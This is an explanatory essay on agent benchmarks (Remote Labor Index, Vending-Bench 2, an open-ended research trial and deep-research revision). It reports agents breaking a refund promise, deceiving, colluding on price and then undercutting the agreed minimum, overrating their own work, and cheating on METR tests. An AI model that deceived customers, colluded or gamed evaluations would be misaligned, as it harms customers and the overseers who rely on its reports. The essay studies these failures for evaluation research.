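Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects that professional freelancers had already completed, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

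When the benchmark launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models succeeded more often, with rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could score at that point. The newer agents also had better software and larger budgets, so the increase doesn't come only from better models.

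According to the Center for AI Safety, agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, so the researchers added a second agent, a critic that inspects each result as a demanding client would. The first agent keeps revising until the critic accepts the result or the budget runs out. The critic improved results in practice, but because it helps decide when to stop, the scores don't show how well an agent working alone can judge when its work is good enough.

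These scores are shares of all projects, not only of projects with sound components, so they aren't conditional acceptance rates. The difference is important because many failures had simpler causes than poor judgment. Among the failed projects of the agents tested at launch, 45.6% were of amateur quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt files. Only 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one picture to the next. (A project could have more than one fault.)

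GPT-5.5's work on one floor plan shows how one good part can hide the poor quality of the whole. The client wanted accurate plans and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have approved the work.

This kind of fault helps explain why an automated judge accepted too many projects. The Center for AI Safety adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then used it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress but not for measuring acceptance rates.

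Scale AI reports that the human evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because almost all the work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 5% of projects would agree about 90% of the time. Agreement may fall as agents improve and more of their work becomes borderline.

The index also leaves out projects that require contact with a client or long-term evaluation. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A client's brief may still leave some requirements unstated, but an agent rarely has to work out what the client should have asked for.

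### A year in business

Vending-Bench 2, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, tests an agent's decisions over a much longer period. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

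Scoring an agent by its final balance rewards some kinds of weighing tradeoffs and replanning. Spending on stock today leaves less cash for tomorrow, and an agent that keeps using a supplier who never delivers will lose money. The final balance also depends on actual results rather than anyone's predictions of them.

But the balance reflects only what affects profit. In TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 earned the highest balance of three models, $8,017. When a customer asked for a refund for an expired chocolate bar, the model agreed and then didn't pay, reasoning that every dollar mattered. A real business owner would probably want the agent to keep such promises without being told. An agent that ignored this unstated requirement could therefore score higher than one that met it.

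*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 made much less money than earlier Claude models but showed none of the deception Andon Labs had seen in them. The balance alone doesn't show whether Opus 4.8's honesty cost it money or it simply ran the business less well.

In the newest test, three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Competition changes the task, so this balance isn't comparable with the balances of agents that ran a business alone.

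Memory limits can also look like poor judgment. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent can see only about 69,000 tokens at once, although a run produces at least 60 million. The software removes older text automatically, so the agent has to rely on notes and reminders. If it orders the same drinks twice, it may have forgotten the first order rather than misjudged demand. Giving it an accurate summary of its records, as in the earlier test for long tasks, would help show which happened.

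### Unpublished research questions

The closest look at holistic judgment comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed enough to make a model unreliable. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers.

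They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had reviewed the literature, run hundreds of experiments and fixed most technical problems without help. Of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The record of each run shows failures in all four abilities. Both agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those systems raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the agents gave serious objections, such as hand-picked data, about the same weight as minor ones. They usually responded by adding caveats instead of collecting better evidence.

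The agents also misjudged how much evidence a publishable claim requires. After trying a few signals inside a model without success, one agent concluded that no useful signal existed. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nobody had told the agent how many signals to test, but a researcher would know that a handful of failures can't support such a broad claim.

The agents were poor at revising their plans. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours to explore several methods, but it settled on one after five hours because an early test looked promising. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

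Finally, both agents stopped too soon. Their own reviewer had never recommended accepting their papers, but they didn't start again, even though each had time left and more than half of its budget for model use.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, two research questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months pursuing their own answers. The collaborators also disagreed about whether the failures came from poor judgment, lack of creativity or a tendency to fixate on an early idea.

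Strictly speaking, neither paper belongs in a conditional acceptance rate, because both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. A program could have caught that. But the experts' main objections would also apply to shorter versions, so the case for poor judgment doesn't depend on the page count.

The AI reviewers' many rejections might show that models can recognise weak research before they can produce good research. But both papers were weak, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the same reviewers the human authors' papers would help to settle this.

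### Whether feedback on the process improves the report

Another way to test judgment is to tell an agent what is wrong with its research and see whether it can improve the report without making the good parts worse. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of three models on 50 research tasks. A judge model scored each report against a list of weighted criteria. Another model looked for patterns in the results and gave the agent advice, such as consulting original financial filings or investigating a neglected topic. For comparison, the agents also revised their first reports without this advice.

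| Model | First report | Revised without advice | Revised with advice | After a second round of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

One round of advice helped every model, while revising without advice made little difference. The agents could fill gaps that the advice pointed out, but they weren't good at finding gaps themselves. A second round made GPT-4.1's reports worse. They met 219 criteria that they had previously failed, but no longer met 281 others.

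Later revisions are riskier because there are fewer unmet criteria left to fix and more met criteria to break. Suppose every revision fixes 30% of the unmet criteria and breaks 15% of those already met. A report that meets 50 of 100 criteria gains 15 and loses 7.5, so it improves. A report that meets 80 gains only 6 and loses 12, so it gets worse. In this example, revision stops helping once a report meets two thirds of the criteria. An agent with good judgment would notice when a full rewrite was likely to do more harm than good.

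The software made this harder because it rewrote the whole report each time. GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of its cited web pages in the second round of advice, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% and lost much less of its earlier work. Keeping good material probably helped, though three models aren't enough to establish that. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also searched far more, which cost more.

Some losses had little to do with judgment. For a financial report on the exchange company CME Group, the advice was to use quarterly filings. The agent found some of the figures but declared one unavailable, so every calculation that depended on it failed. The revision also lost figures that had been correct in the first draft. The report's score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

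Better parts can therefore improve the whole, but improving some parts can also damage others. After the first round of advice, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher on facts and analysis but lower on presentation. A manager would have to judge whether that report was preferable. The scores also don't show how much the reports really improved, because the agents received advice based on the same criteria the judge used for scoring.

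### Which abilities the tests measure

The tests differ in how much they reveal about each ability:

| Test | Weighing the parts | Unstated requirements | Revising the plan | Knowing when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge decisions | Partly, when a fix harms other code | Yes, through project standards | Little | Partly, through the decision to submit |
| Remote Labor Index | Included in the verdict but not separated | Some, but the projects are well defined | Not separated | A critic helps the newer agents |
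| Vending-Bench | Yes, where it affects profit | Only those that affect profit | Yes, as conditions change | No, the year has a fixed length |
| Unpublished research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revised reports | Partly, by keeping good material | Few, once the agent gets advice | Partly, with guidance | No, researchers set the number of rounds |

The test using unpublished research questions measures judgment about whole outcomes best, because Kirgis and colleagues read the full record of each run. Evaluators could learn more from the other tests by doing the same. For Vending-Bench, an experienced shop owner could read the records and say which decisions were sensible given what the agent knew. That would separate good decisions from lucky ones, and would count the unpaid refund against the agent.

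### Why a rejection doesn't reveal its cause

Failures caused by memory limits, unclear briefs or broken tools can look like poor judgment. Kirgis and colleagues had to repair a bug in their agent's software during their experiment. If an agent fails because a program crashes, a researcher can repair the program and let the agent continue from the same point. If the agent then succeeds, it probably didn't need better judgment.

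Disagreement among evaluators also limits what a score can show. If maintainers reject about a third of good human code, 100% acceptance isn't a realistic target for an AI system. Including human work that other experts have already accepted gives the test a fair comparison, provided the evaluators don't know which work is human.

Practice on similar tasks can have the opposite effect and make judgment look better than it is. In METR's first coding trial, the agent sometimes found the human developer's solution online, and the researchers excluded those attempts. Scale AI calculates its scores from 230 private projects and publishes only 10 examples. Even so, a model that has trained on hundreds of similar projects may have learned what evaluators like without becoming better at unfamiliar work. Cheating can also distort scores, as it badly distorted METR's time horizons.

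These tests can't show that subtask feedback caused a model's failure, or that outcome feedback would have prevented it. They examine finished models, and we can't tell from the results how each was trained. A developer may have used step grades, outcome grades, human examples and much else. Sabharwal and colleagues gave feedback on the research process, but only as advice during the task, which didn't change the model.

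METR raises the possibility that training on automatic tests makes models better at what those tests can check than at the rest of the job. Testing this would require comparing models whose training is known. Researchers could take two copies of one model, train one on grades for parts of tasks and the other on grades for finished work, and give both the same new assignments. Experts who didn't know which copy had produced which result could then judge the work that passed every check.
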